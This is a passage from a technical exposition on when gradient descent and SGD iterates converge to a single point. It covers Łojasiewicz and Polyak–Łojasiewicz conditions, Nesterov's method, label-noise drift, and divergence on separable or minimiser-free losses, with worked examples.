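A vanishing gradient does not guarantee that the parameters settle on one point, because their path can still be infinitely long. Along the flow, f falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient norm. The total fall is finite, so the integral of the squared norm is too. The length of the path, however, is the integral of the norm. If the norm decays like 1/t, the first integral is finite and the second is infinite. Likewise, the convergence proofs for SGD bound the sum of η_t‖∇F(x_t)‖², but how far the gradients can move the parameters depends on the sum of η_t‖∇F(x_t)‖.

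Mahony and colleagues call such counterexamples "very few and far between" in practice. A function has to be very flat near its minimisers to behave like this, and there are two standard ways to rule out this behaviour.

### If the stationary points are isolated

One way to ensure that the parameters settle on one point is to assume that the stationary points do not form a connected curve or surface. Dereich and Kassing prove that the gradient tends to zero on bounded runs under conditions that include step sizes with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. Their Theorem 1.2 adds the assumption that the set of stationary points contains no continuum, meaning that one cannot assign a different stationary point to every number between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the iterates of a bounded run converge almost surely to a stationary point. Any finite or countable set of stationary points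 satisfies the added assumption, as with the function x⁴/4 − x²/2, whose only stationary points are −1, 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, the gradient and the distance between successive iterates both tend to zero. Suppose that the iterates do not converge. Then some coordinate keeps oscillating between two values a < b. Because the steps shrink, the coordinate comes arbitrarily close to every number c between a and b infinitely often. The run is bounded, so for each c the iterates have a limit point whose coordinate equals c. The gradient tends to zero along the run, so this point is stationary. Each c gives a different stationary point, and together they form a continuum.

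The assumption fails for the flat valley, the Mexican hat and the simplest network with two layers. This network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If it is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. The minimisers fill the hyperbola ab = 1, because multiplying one weight by any nonzero number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Networks with more parameters than training examples typically have whole surfaces of zero-loss solutions, so Theorem 1.2 does not apply to them.

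### The Łojasiewicz inequality

The other way allows a continuum of stationary points but limits how flat F may be around them. F satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality at a stationary point x* if there are constants c > 0 and β, with 1/2 ≤ β < 1, such that

‖∇F(x)‖ ≥ c |F(x) − F(x*)|^β

for all x in some neighbourhood of x*. For x²/2, the gradient norm is |x| = √2 · F^(1/2), so β is 1/2. For x⁴ it is 4|x|³ = 4F^(3/4), so β is 3/4. The flatter the function, the closer β is to 1.

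Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved in the 1960s that every analytic function satisfies the inequality at each of its stationary points. A function is analytic if, around every point, it equals a convergent power series. Two decades later he used the inequality to show that gradient flow on an analytic function either converges to a single point or diverges to infinity. According to Mahony and colleagues, the result appeared in French at an obscure Italian workshop, and other mathematicians took it up only in the 1990s.

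The argument bounds the length of the path. Let G(t) be the gap F(x(t)) − F(x*), where x* is a point to which the path keeps returning arbitrarily closely, and assume that G stays positive. The speed of the flow equals the gradient norm, so

- G falls at the rate ‖∇F‖² = ‖∇F‖ · speed, which by the inequality is at least cG^β · speed.
- Dividing by cG^β, the speed is at most the rate at which G^(1−β)/(c(1 − β)) falls.
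- Integrating over time, the remaining length of the path is at most G^(1−β)/(c(1 − β)).

A path of finite length converges to a single point. The inequality holds only near x*, but a path that starts close enough to x* is too short to leave the region where it holds. For G = x²/2, with c = √2 and β = 1/2, the bound on the length is √(2G) = |x|, which is the distance to the minimum.

The Mexican hat narrowly fails the condition. Along the spiral, the gradient norm is almost equal to f, which corresponds to β = 1. With β = 1, the same integration bounds the length by the logarithm of the ratio of the starting gap to the current gap, and this bound grows without limit as the gap closes.

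Absil and colleagues extend the theorem from the flow to algorithms that take finite steps. Each step must reduce F by at least a fixed fraction of the gradient norm times the distance moved, and the algorithm must not move if F does not decrease. Gradient descent on an L-smooth function with a step size of at most 1/L meets these conditions, with a fraction of one half. On an analytic function, its iterates therefore either go off to infinity or converge to a single point.

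### Step sizes that let noisy runs settle

The length argument fails with noise, because noise moves the parameters without lowering F. For example, the function x²/2 satisfies the inequality with the best possible exponent, but y never settles when the step sizes are t^(−1/2). A theorem that SGD settles on one point therefore needs conditions on the step sizes as well as on F.

Dereich and Kassing's Theorem 1.6 takes steps proportional to t^(−p), with 1/2 < p ≤ 1. The noise is unbiased, and its q-th moment satisfies a bound of the form E‖noise‖^q ≤ C·t^(sq) for some q ≥ 2, so that its typical size may grow like t^s. If F satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality at every stationary point and its gradient is Lipschitz on bounded regions, then every run that stays bounded converges almost surely to a stationary point, provided that

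p > (2/3)(1 + s) and q > 1/(2p − s − 1).

For noise of constant size, s is 0, so the first condition becomes p > 2/3. Bounded variance is enough with steps of 1/t, but with steps of t^(−0.7) the theorem requires a bounded moment of order higher than 2.5. If the noise grows like t^(1/4), p must exceed 5/6.

A rough calculation shows where the 2/3 comes from. The noise keeps the squared gradient on the order of the step size, as it does for x in the flat valley, so the gradient norm is of order t^(−p/2). Multiplying this by the step size gives t^(−3p/2), and the sum of these terms is finite exactly when p > 2/3. The same calculation with growing noise gives a threshold of (2/3)(1 + s).

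The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The calculation adds up the absolute values of the gradients, but in the flat valley the gradients in x keep changing sign and largely cancel, so the parameters converge for every p > 1/2. Węgrzyn (2026), in *Convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent under Łojasiewicz conditions*, compares the exponents in the literature. An earlier theorem by Tadić requires p > 3/4 for noise of constant size. Węgrzyn's own results need only p > 1/2, but they assume a version of the inequality that holds everywhere, and they give rates for the gap in F, not for the position of the parameters.

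At the other extreme, the steps can shrink too fast. Dereich and Kassing point out that for p > 1 the iterates of a bounded run converge under mild conditions on the noise, but not necessarily to a stationary point. For instance, noiseless gradient descent on x²/2, starting at x = 1 with step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, converges to x = 1/2, where the gradient is 1/2. Parameters that have stopped moving at the end of a decaying schedule are therefore only weak evidence of a stationary point.

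Theorem 1.6 applies to some neural networks. Dereich and Kassing prove that the expected loss is an analytic function of the parameters if the activation function and the loss function are analytic and the data lie in a bounded region. The sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and softplus are analytic activations. If a run on such a network stays bounded, SGD with suitable steps converges to a single parameter vector, even if the minimisers form a continuum. But the theorem does not prove that runs stay bounded, and the limit is only guaranteed to be a stationary point, so it may be a saddle.

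### When the noise dies out at the minimum

The theorems so far require the step size to shrink, but this may be unnecessary for networks that can fit every training example exactly. At a perfect fit, the gradient of each example's loss is zero, so choosing examples at random adds no noise to the gradient.

Kassing and Kruse (2026), in *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition*, study SGD with a constant step size in this setting. They assume that near some local minimiser F is L-smooth, twice continuously differentiable and satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality with β = 1/2, and that the variance of the noise is at most σ times the gap in F. The nearby minimisers then form a smooth surface. F curves upwards perpendicular to this surface, which pulls the parameters back towards it. Nothing comparable stops them from drifting along the surface,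 just as in the flat valley, but the noise fades as they approach it.

They prove that for any step size below 2/(L + σ/2) and any δ > 0, the minimiser has a neighbourhood such that SGD started there converges with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit is a random local minimiser on the surface, and the iterates approach it exponentially fast.

The flat valley shows why. Suppose the step size is still 0.1, but x now has no noise and the noise in y has standard deviation |x|. If x starts at 1, it shrinks by 10 per cent at each step, so the total variance of y is 0.01 · (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) ≈ 0.053. y therefore converges, typically to a point about 0.23 from its starting value. With noise of constant size, the same step size gave a standard deviation of 100 after a million steps.

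### Convex objectives and Nesterov's method

If F is convex, L-smooth and has a minimiser, gradient descent with step size 1/L converges to a single minimiser without any Łojasiewicz inequality. No step increases the distance to any minimiser, so the iterates stay bounded and a subsequence of them converges to some point. That point is a minimiser because the values of F tend to the minimum. The distance from the iterates to this point therefore never increases, and since it gets arbitrarily close to zero along the subsequence, it tends to zero for the whole sequence.

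Convexity alone does not make every sensible method converge, however. In *A Bestiary of Counterexamples in Smooth Convex Optimization*, Bolte and Pauwels (2021) construct convex functions in the plane, with as many derivatives as one likes, on which well-known methods drive F to its minimum but the iterates never settle on one point. One of these methods is gradient descent with exact line search, in which each step moves to the lowest point along the direction of steepest descent. Here the minimisers fill a square with rounded corners, and the iterates circle around it forever. Minimising over one coordinate at a time produces the same sequence of points on the same function, so it also fails to converge.

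For the most famous method in convex optimisation, the question stayed open for 42 years. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov introduced an accelerated form of gradient descent, which adds momentum:

x_{k+1} = y_k − (1/L)∇F(y_k)

y_{k+1} = x_{k+1} + ((t_k − 1)/t_{k+1})(x_{k+1} − x_k)

The numbers t_k grow roughly like k/2. The gap in F after k steps is of order 1/k², compared with 1/k for plain gradient descent. But momentum can carry the iterates past a minimiser and away from it, so the argument that relies on shrinking distances fails. Researchers had proved that the iterates converge for variants with slightly stronger damping, but for Nesterov's own choice only in one dimension or under restrictive assumptions.

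Ernest Ryu announced on X on 21 October 2025 that the continuous-time version of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method converges to a single minimiser, and on 24 October that the algorithm itself does too. Jang and Ryu (2025) give the proof in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* and describe how ChatGPT helped them find it. In *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes*, Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen (2025) built on the first announcement and proved the result for the algorithm independently of the second. Their result also covers infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, where convergence is in a weaker sense, and FISTA, a popular variant for objectives with a non-smooth part.

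The proof is surprisingly simple. For each minimiser z, Nesterov's analysis provides an energy

E_k(z) = t_{k−1}²(F(x_k) − min F) + (L/2)‖z_k − z‖²,

where z_k = x_k + (t_{k−1} − 1)(x_k − x_{k−1}) is a point extrapolated from the last two iterates. The energy never increases, so it converges. From this it follows that the iterates are bounded and that every point to which they keep returning is a minimiser. Suppose that there are two such points, v and w.

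- In the difference E_k(v) − E_k(w) the terms with F cancel. The difference converges, because both energies do.
- Let h_k = ‖x_k − v‖² − ‖x_k − w‖². The update rule gives h_{k+1} = (1 − 1/t_k)h_k + (1/t_k)c_{k+1}, where c_k is 2/L times the difference of the energies.
- Each step therefore moves h_k a fraction 1/t_k of the way towards c_{k+1}, which itself converges. These fractions have an infinite sum, since t_k grows only linearly, so h_k converges to the same limit.
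- When x_k is close to v, h_k is close to −‖v − w‖². When x_k is close to w, h_k is close to +‖v − w‖². A convergent sequence cannot keep returning to two different values, so v = w.

The proof does not show how fast the iterates approach their limit. Others have since used the technique for more complicated problems. For example, Condat, Sadiev and Richtárik (2026), in *A Nesterov-Accelerated Primal-Dual Splitting Algorithm for Convex Nonsmooth Optimization*, prove that the iterates converge for an accelerated method that also handles linear constraints.

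All of these results are for exact gradients. For noisy gradients, Madariaga (2026) proves in *Convergence of the Iterates of the Stochastic Proximal Gradient Method* that the iterates converge almost surely to a random minimiser. The objective is the sum of two convex functions, only one of which must be smooth. At each step, the method randomly samples both functions, takes a gradient step on the smooth one, and then moves to the point that minimises the other plus a penalty for distance from where the gradient step ended. If this other function is zero, the method is ordinary SGD.

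The theorem requires a minimiser at which the sampled gradients have finite variance, but their size may grow arbitrarily fast away from that point. The step sizes must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. Each step can then increase the expected squared distance to a minimiser by at most a term proportional to the squared step size, and these increases have a finite sum. Weissmann applies the same principle to the values of F, using a theorem by Robbins and Siegmund about random quantities that decrease on average, apart from errors with a finite sum. The flat valley satisfies all of Madariaga's conditions if the steps are 1/t. If they are t^(−1/2), only the condition on the squares fails, but the theorem's conclusion no longer holds.

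### Drifting along a set of solutions

In the flat valley, the movement along the minimisers has no preferred direction. When the minimisers lie on a curve, noise can also push the parameters steadily one way. Researchers have studied this drift most closely for SGD with label noise, which adds a new random error to an example's target each time it uses the example. This noise persists even if the network fits the original data perfectly.

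The network with two weights shows the mechanism when its target is randomly 1 + δ or 1 − δ instead of 1. If e is the error, ab minus the noisy target, then one step changes a by −ηbe and b by −ηae. Expanding the squares shows that each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²e².

Without label noise, e quickly tends to zero, so a² − b² stops changing and the run ends at some point of the hyperbola ab = 1. With label noise, e² averages at least δ², so a² − b² keeps shrinking until a and b are almost equal. In a run that starts at a = 2 and b = 1/2, with η = 0.01 and δ = 1, a² − b² falls from 3.75 to about 1.4 after 10,000 steps and to about 0.02 after 50,000. During this time, ab fluctuates around 1 by about 0.1.

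The drift reduces the curvature of F. It does not lower F itself, because every point on the hyperbola has the same expected loss and zero gradient. On the hyperbola, the second derivatives of F in a and b add up to a² + b², which is 4.25 at the start and 2 when a = b = 1.

A smaller fixed step size shrinks the fluctuations and the gradient but only slows the drift, which takes about 1/(η²δ²) steps. If the step size decreases during training, the total drift depends on the sum of the squared step sizes, as it did for the random walk. If that sum is finite, the parameters stop partway along the hyperbola. The sum is infinite for step sizes proportional to t^(−1/2), so a² − b² eventually goes to zero.

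Blanc and colleagues (2019) describe this behaviour for neural networks in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. In directions that change the network's predictions on the training data, the loss pulls the parameters back, and they fluctuate within a distance of order √η. In the remaining directions, the loss does not pull them back, so a small systematic term in the update accumulates over many steps.

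*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) derives the motion along the set of solutions in the limit of small step sizes. On that set, the covariance of the label noise is δ² times the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Because the Hessian is zero in directions along the set, the noise has no component in those directions. It pushes the parameters off the set, and the parameters return to a slightly different place because the set and the surrounding loss are curved. Reaching the set takes far less time than moving along it. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, for the networks it studies, the loss first falls to zero exponentially fast in the same limit.

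Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, tested the drift by starting networks at solutions that fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data. They reached one such solution by training on the full data set at every step. They produced a worse one by training the network first on random labels and then on the true ones, giving it a test accuracy of 48 per cent. Ordinary SGD would stay at either solution, since both the gradient and its noise vanish there. When each label had a 20 per cent chance of being flipped, SGD left both solutions. It reached the test accuracy of a normally trained network from the first and came within 1 per cent of that accuracy from the second.

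## What if there is no minimiser to reach?

Most of the theorems about parameters converging to a single point either cover only bounded runs or allow the parameters to go to infinity instead. For some common losses, F has no stationary point, so the gradient can approach zero only if the parameters go to infinity.

### A loss that always has room to fall

Take a classifier with a single weight w that predicts the label of an input x, +1 or −1, from the sign of wx. Its logistic loss on an example with label y is log(1 + e^(−ywx)). Suppose the training set contains the input 1 with label +1 and the input −1 with label −1. Every positive w classifies both correctly, so the data are separable, and both examples have the same loss:

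F(w) = log(1 + e^(−w))

F(w) is positive for every w and tends to zero as w grows, so its infimum is zero and no w attains it. Its slope, −1/(1 + e^w), is never zero. Yet F satisfies every assumption of the average-gradient theorem. It is bounded below, its second derivative is at most 1/4, and SGD has no noise here because both examples have the same gradient.

Under gradient flow, w grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^w). Starting from w = 0, integration gives w + e^w = t + 1, so w is close to ln t for large t. At t = 10⁶, w is about 13.8, and the loss and the size of the gradient are both about 10⁻⁶. At t = 10¹², w is about 27.6. The gradient tends to zero, but the loss has no minimiser for w to approach.

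A single wrong label can create a minimiser. If one example in ten has its label flipped, the average loss is 0.9 log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1 log(1 + e^w), which has a minimiser at w = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Whether a minimiser exists therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

In the separable example, F approaches its infimum, but a run that goes to infinity need not do so. The function F(w) = w²(w² + 3)/(1 + w²)² has its minimum, 0, at w = 0. It rises to 1.125 at w = √3 and then falls towards 1. Gradient flow from w = 2 goes to infinity. At t = 10⁶ it has reached w ≈ 53, where the slope has magnitude about 0.00001 and F is still about 1 above its minimum.

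### Weights that diverge in a fixed direction

If a linear classifier has several weights, its predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector, and the direction can converge while the length grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it does so for gradient descent on separable data. To simplify the notation, they multiply each input by its label, so that a weight vector w classifies example n correctly when w·x_n > 0. The loss must be smooth and decreasing, with an exponential tail like that of the logistic loss. The starting point is arbitrary, and the step size is constant and below a limit set by the smoothness of the loss and the size of the data. Then

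w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·x_n ≥ 1 for every example. Its direction is that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t.

The exponential tail of the loss explains the direction of w. As w gets longer, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient. If w·x_n is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first has e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times the weight of the second. The nearest examples therefore determine the direction of w, just as they determine the maximum-margin separator.

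The direction converges slowly, with an error that falls like 1/ln t for almost all data sets, while the loss falls like 1/t. Two examples with inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1, show the difference. With weights (a, b) and the exponential loss e^(−2a) + e^(−b), gradient flow from zero gives a = ½ ln(1 + 4t) and b = ln(1 + t). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2).

| Time t | Loss | Gradient norm | Length of weight vector | Angle to maximum-margin direction |
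|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.00125 | 0.0011 | 8.1 | 4.4° |
| 10⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 15.8 | 2.3° |
| 10¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 31.2 | 1.1° |

Halving the angle requires squaring the training time. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why it can help to keep training long after the classifier has fitted every training example, even if the loss on held-out data rises. This loss can rise because the penalty for a misclassified example grows with the length of w. They also note that the limiting direction is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam can lead to a different one.

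### Stochastic gradients and deep networks

Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) report in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* that Nacson and colleagues extended the linear result to SGD with a fixed step size. The step size can stay fixed because the noise vanishes as the weights grow, as it does near a perfect fit.

The theory for deep networks mostly covers homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all parameters by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A fully connected network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) and no bias terms is homogeneous, with L equal to its number of layers. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its parameters lowers the logistic loss, so again no minimiser exists.

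Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analyse training once the loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy. Their results hold for gradient flow, and for gradient descent if the network is smooth. The parameter norm grows like (ln t)^(1/L), and every limit point of the parameters' direction satisfies the first-order optimality (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin. These conditions guarantee the largest margin for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, just as a zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum.

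*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proves that under gradient flow the direction of the parameters converges to a single limit. The proof assumes the network is definable, a technical condition that standard layers satisfy and that rules out endless oscillation. Without it, the direction can circle forever, as the parameters themselves do on the Mexican hat function.

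Schechtman and Schreuder study SGD with a constant step size, including on ReLU networks. They prove that the direction of the parameter vector approaches the set of KKT directions, but not that it converges to one of them. As the parameter vector grows, a step of fixed size turns it less, so the effective step size for the direction shrinks. They assume that the network eventually classifies all the training data correctly and never again comes close to an error. This is a substantial assumption, because noise could in principle undo a perfect fit.

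This growth is hard to see in a finite run. Between t = 10³ and t = 10⁶, ln t doubles. If the norm follows (ln t)^(1/L) exactly, it doubles for a linear classifier but rises by only 7 per cent for a network with ten layers. Decreasing step sizes make the growth even harder to see. In the one-weight example, a million steps of size 1/t take w from 0 to only about 2.6. To speed up the process, Lyu and Li trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a step size that increased as the loss fell. After 9,000 passes through the data, the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the margin relative to the size of the parameters was still growing.

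### Squared loss can lack a minimiser too

The cause is not always the shape of the loss function. Suppose a network with two hidden units has to learn x², using the smooth activation ψ(z) = log(1 + e^z), called softplus. For a small number h, the network can compute

(4/h²) · (ψ(hx) + ψ(−hx) − 2ψ(0)) ≈ x² − h²x⁴/24.

For inputs between −1 and 1, h = 0.1 gives an error of at most about 0.0004 with output weights of 400. With h = 0.01, the error falls to about 0.000004 and the output weights rise to 40,000. The squared error can therefore be as small as one likes. But a softplus network grows at most linearly for large inputs, so it cannot equal x² everywhere.

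Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) prove in *SAD Neural Networks* that such a network cannot even fit x² exactly on a large enough finite data set. Their theorem covers all polynomials of degree two or more and several common smooth activations. For a sufficiently large network, the infimum of the loss is zero, but no parameters attain it. They also prove that gradient flow on a broad class of smooth networks either converges to a stationary point or goes to infinity. In the polynomial problem, any flow whose loss falls below some positive threshold goes to infinity, while the loss tends to zero.

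The proofs do not extend to SGD. Kranz and colleagues saw the parameter norm grow as the loss fell in experiments with SGD and Adam on polynomial targets, and with other networks on differential equations and MNIST. This growth is consistent with divergence, but a finite run cannot establish it. The result also depends on the activation function, because the polynomial problem does have minimisers with ReLU.

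### Weight decay changes the objective

Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, known as weight decay or an L² penalty, creates a minimiser. For the one-weight example, the new objective is

log(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2)w².

Its slope is zero where λw = 1/(1 + e^w), which puts the minimiser at w ≈ 7.2 when λ = 10⁻⁴. Gradient flow on the original loss passes this point at t ≈ 1,390 and keeps going. With λ = 10⁻⁸ the minimiser is at w ≈ 15.7, and it moves off to infinity as λ tends to zero.

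The same remedy works for any continuous loss F that is never negative. At a distance of more than √(2F(0)/λ) from the origin, the penalty alone exceeds F(0), which is the value of the penalised objective at the origin. Any minimiser therefore lies within that distance, and one exists because a continuous function on a closed ball attains its minimum.

However, the minimiser belongs to the penalised objective. At w ≈ 7.2 the original loss still has a slope of about −0.0007, which the penalty exactly cancels, so the measured gradient is zero only if it includes the penalty. In the example with two weights, a penalty with λ = 10⁻⁴ also turns the minimiser 3.8° away from the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues cite a result of Rosset and colleagues that this angle shrinks to zero as λ does.

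### Converge or diverge

For SGD without a penalty, the most general result is a dichotomy. Patel, Zhang and Tian, in *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, state that with probability one the iterates either converge to a stationary point or go to infinity. F has to be bounded below, and its gradient needs to be Lipschitz only on bounded regions, with a constant that may differ from region to region. The gradient estimates must be unbiased, with a mean square that is bounded on each bounded region but may grow in any way further out. The step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. (A more general version allows noise of infinite variance.)

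The claim that bounded runs converge to a single point is too strong. These assumptions include exact gradients as a special case, and gradient descent with steps of 1/t can spiral forever towards a circle of minimisers, much like the flow on the Mexican hat. In an earlier version of the argument, Patel and Zhang use the Borel–Cantelli lemma to argue that the iterates cross the boundary of any given ball only finitely often. With these step sizes, the lemma rules out infinitely many steps longer than any fixed length, but a slow drift can still cross the boundary repeatedly in ever shorter steps. The weaker conclusion that F converges and the gradient tends to zero on bounded runs does not depend on this step of the argument. For exact gradients, *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients* (Patel and Berahas, 2022) proves only that the limit points of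 a bounded run form a connected set of stationary points, which may be infinite.

F can also increase without limit when the parameter goes to infinity. Patel and Berahas construct a function of one variable on which this happens under gradient descent with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. F has slope −1 at every iterate, but each step jumps over a dip and lands higher on the other side. After a million steps the parameter is at about 14.4 and F has risen from 0 to about 7.2. In another of their examples, F goes to infinity while the gradient tends to zero. Both functions are bounded below. This cannot happen if F is globally L-smooth, but here the dips become narrower and more sharply curved further out.

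Patel and colleagues therefore add an assumption that limits the curvature and the noise together. Let G(x) bound the mean square of the gradient estimate at x, and let ℓ(x) be the largest rate at which the gradient changes between x and any point within a distance of √G(x). The assumption is that for some constants C₁, C₂ and C₃, at every x,

ℓ(x)G(x) + ‖∇F(x)‖²/ℓ(x) ≤ C₁ + C₂(F(x) − inf F) + C₃‖∇F(x)‖².

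Under this assumption, F(x_t) converges to a finite value with probability one, even if the parameters diverge, and the lower limit of the gradient norm is zero. If F also grows to infinity in every direction, as it does with weight decay, the parameters cannot diverge. The assumption fails in the climbing example because after k steps ℓ has grown in proportion to k, while F has grown only like ½ ln k.

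Patel and colleagues admit they have no simple interpretation of this assumption, and it fails for the small network they use to motivate their work. This network multiplies its input by four weights in turn, and they train it with a logistic loss and an L² penalty. They show that its gradient is not globally Lipschitz and that the variance of its gradient estimates is unbounded. If three of the weights equal r and the fourth is zero, the left side of the condition grows at least like r¹², and the right side at most like r⁶. The theorem therefore does not rule out that this network's loss diverges under SGD, even though the penalty guarantees a minimiser.

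### Assuming or proving that runs stay bounded

Many convergence theorems simply assume bounded iterates, including those of Dereich and Kassing. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, trace the assumption back to Ljung's first results on the paths of SGD and call it "prohibitively strong" unless one can verify it in advance. They prove boundedness from three conditions on F instead:

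- F is L-smooth and its gradient norm is bounded everywhere.
- For every c below the supremum of F, the set of points where F ≤ c is bounded.
- For some ε > 0, the set of points where the gradient norm is at most ε is bounded.

The noise must have mean zero and a bounded q-th moment for some q ≥ 2, and the step sizes are proportional to t^(−p) with 2/(q + 2) < p ≤ 1. In the proof, the iterates keep returning to the neighbourhood of the stationary points. Because the gradient is bounded, they can travel only a limited distance from there in any fixed amount of flow time. Late in the run, the noise is too weak to stop the descent from bringing them back.

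Simple losses already show how hard it is to meet all three conditions at once.

| Loss | Smooth, bounded gradient | Bounded sets F ≤ c | Small gradients only in a bounded region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, separable data, one weight | yes | no | no |
| The same with one label in ten flipped | yes | yes | yes |
| Logistic loss, separable data, with weight decay | no | yes | yes |
| Two-weight network, (ab − 1)²/2 | no | no | no |
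| Two-weight network with weight decay | no | yes | yes |

Adding weight decay makes the second and third conditions hold but makes the first fail, because the gradient of (λ/2)‖w‖² grows in proportion to ‖w‖. For the separable logistic loss, all three hold if the penalty is instead λ√(1 + w²), which grows only linearly.

This replacement does not help networks with hidden layers. Mertikopoulos and colleagues list networks with sigmoid activations among the typical applications. But if a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without changing the loss, so without a penalty some of the sets F ≤ c are unbounded. The gradient with respect to the input weights is proportional to the output weight, so it is typically unbounded with or without a penalty. For such networks, we still have to assume that the run stays bounded unless the training procedure enforces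 it, for instance by projecting the parameters back into a fixed ball after every step.

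## How far from a minimiser can a point with a small gradient be?

On an L-smooth function, a point with gradient norm g is at least g/L away from every minimiser. Showing that the point is also close to a minimiser requires a lower bound on how fast the gradient grows with distance from the minimisers. The average-gradient theorem contains no such condition.

### Four points with the same gradient

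Each of these functions of one variable has a slope of magnitude 10⁻⁶ at the point shown. The last one uses the sigmoid σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), an activation function that rises from 0 to 1.

| Function | Point | Distance to the minimiser | F above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻⁸x²/2 | 100 | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| x⁴/4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| (σ(w) − 0.9)²/2 | −13.7 | 15.9 | 0.405 |

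The distances differ by a factor of a hundred million, and flatter parabolas can make that factor as large as we like. For any distance D, the function (10⁻⁶/D)x²/2 has a slope of 10⁻⁶ at distance D from its minimiser.

The point on the flat parabola is the farthest from a minimiser, but its gap in F is small. If F is convex, the gap is at most the gradient norm times the distance to a minimiser, which here is 10⁻⁶ × 100 = 10⁻⁴. The sigmoid example is not convex, and its gap is about 25,000 times larger than this product.

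That example is a network with a single sigmoid unit, an input of 1 and a target of 0.9. By the chain rule, its gradient is the error times the slope of the sigmoid:

(σ(w) − 0.9) · σ(w)(1 − σ(w))

At w = −13.7 the output is about 0.000001, so the error is almost as large as it can be. But the sigmoid is nearly flat there, with a slope of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the product of the error and the slope is tiny. Practitioners call such a unit saturated. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 needs about a million steps to leave this plateau.

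Switching to the logistic loss removes the plateau. With one label in ten flipped, this loss has the same minimiser, w = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, but its slope is σ(w) − 0.9, without the factor σ(1 − σ). At w = −13.7 the slope is −0.9, and gradient descent with the same step size reaches positive w in 17 steps. Changing the loss removes this factor only for the output unit. If a sigmoid unit in an earlier layer saturates, the gradient for its incoming weights still contains σ(1 − σ), whatever the loss.

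### Strong convexity

The simplest condition that turns a gradient into a distance is strong convexity. F is μ-strongly convex, for some μ > 0, if for all x and y

F(y) ≥ F(x) + ∇F(x)·(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖².

For a function with second derivatives, this means that F curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, obtain a bound on the gap by minimising both sides over y. The left side becomes min F. The right side is smallest at y = x − ∇F(x)/μ, where it equals F(x) − ‖∇F(x)‖²/(2μ). Therefore

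F(x) − min F ≤ ‖∇F(x)‖²/(2μ).

For the distance, apply the definition again, starting from the minimiser x*, where the gradient is zero. It gives F(x) − min F ≥ (μ/2)‖x − x*‖². Combining the two inequalities,

‖x − x*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(x)‖/μ.

Both bounds are exact for the parabolas in the table. With μ = 10⁻⁸ and a gradient of 10⁻⁶, the distance bound is 100, which is the point's actual distance from the minimiser. The function x⁴/4 is not strongly convex, because its curvature is zero at the minimum.

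Adding weight decay to a convex loss makes the penalised objective strongly convex, because the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² adds λ to the curvature in every direction. For logistic regression with λ = 10⁻⁴, if the gradient of the penalised objective has norm 10⁻⁶, the weights are within 0.01 of that objective's minimiser. The loss of a network with hidden layers can curve downwards by more than λ, in which case this argument fails.

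### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Strong convexity allows only one minimiser, so it excludes the flat valley x²/2 in the plane. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition keeps the bound on the gap and drops everything else:

‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(x) − min F) for all x.

The derivation above shows that a strongly convex function satisfies PL with the same μ. The flat valley satisfies it with μ = 1.

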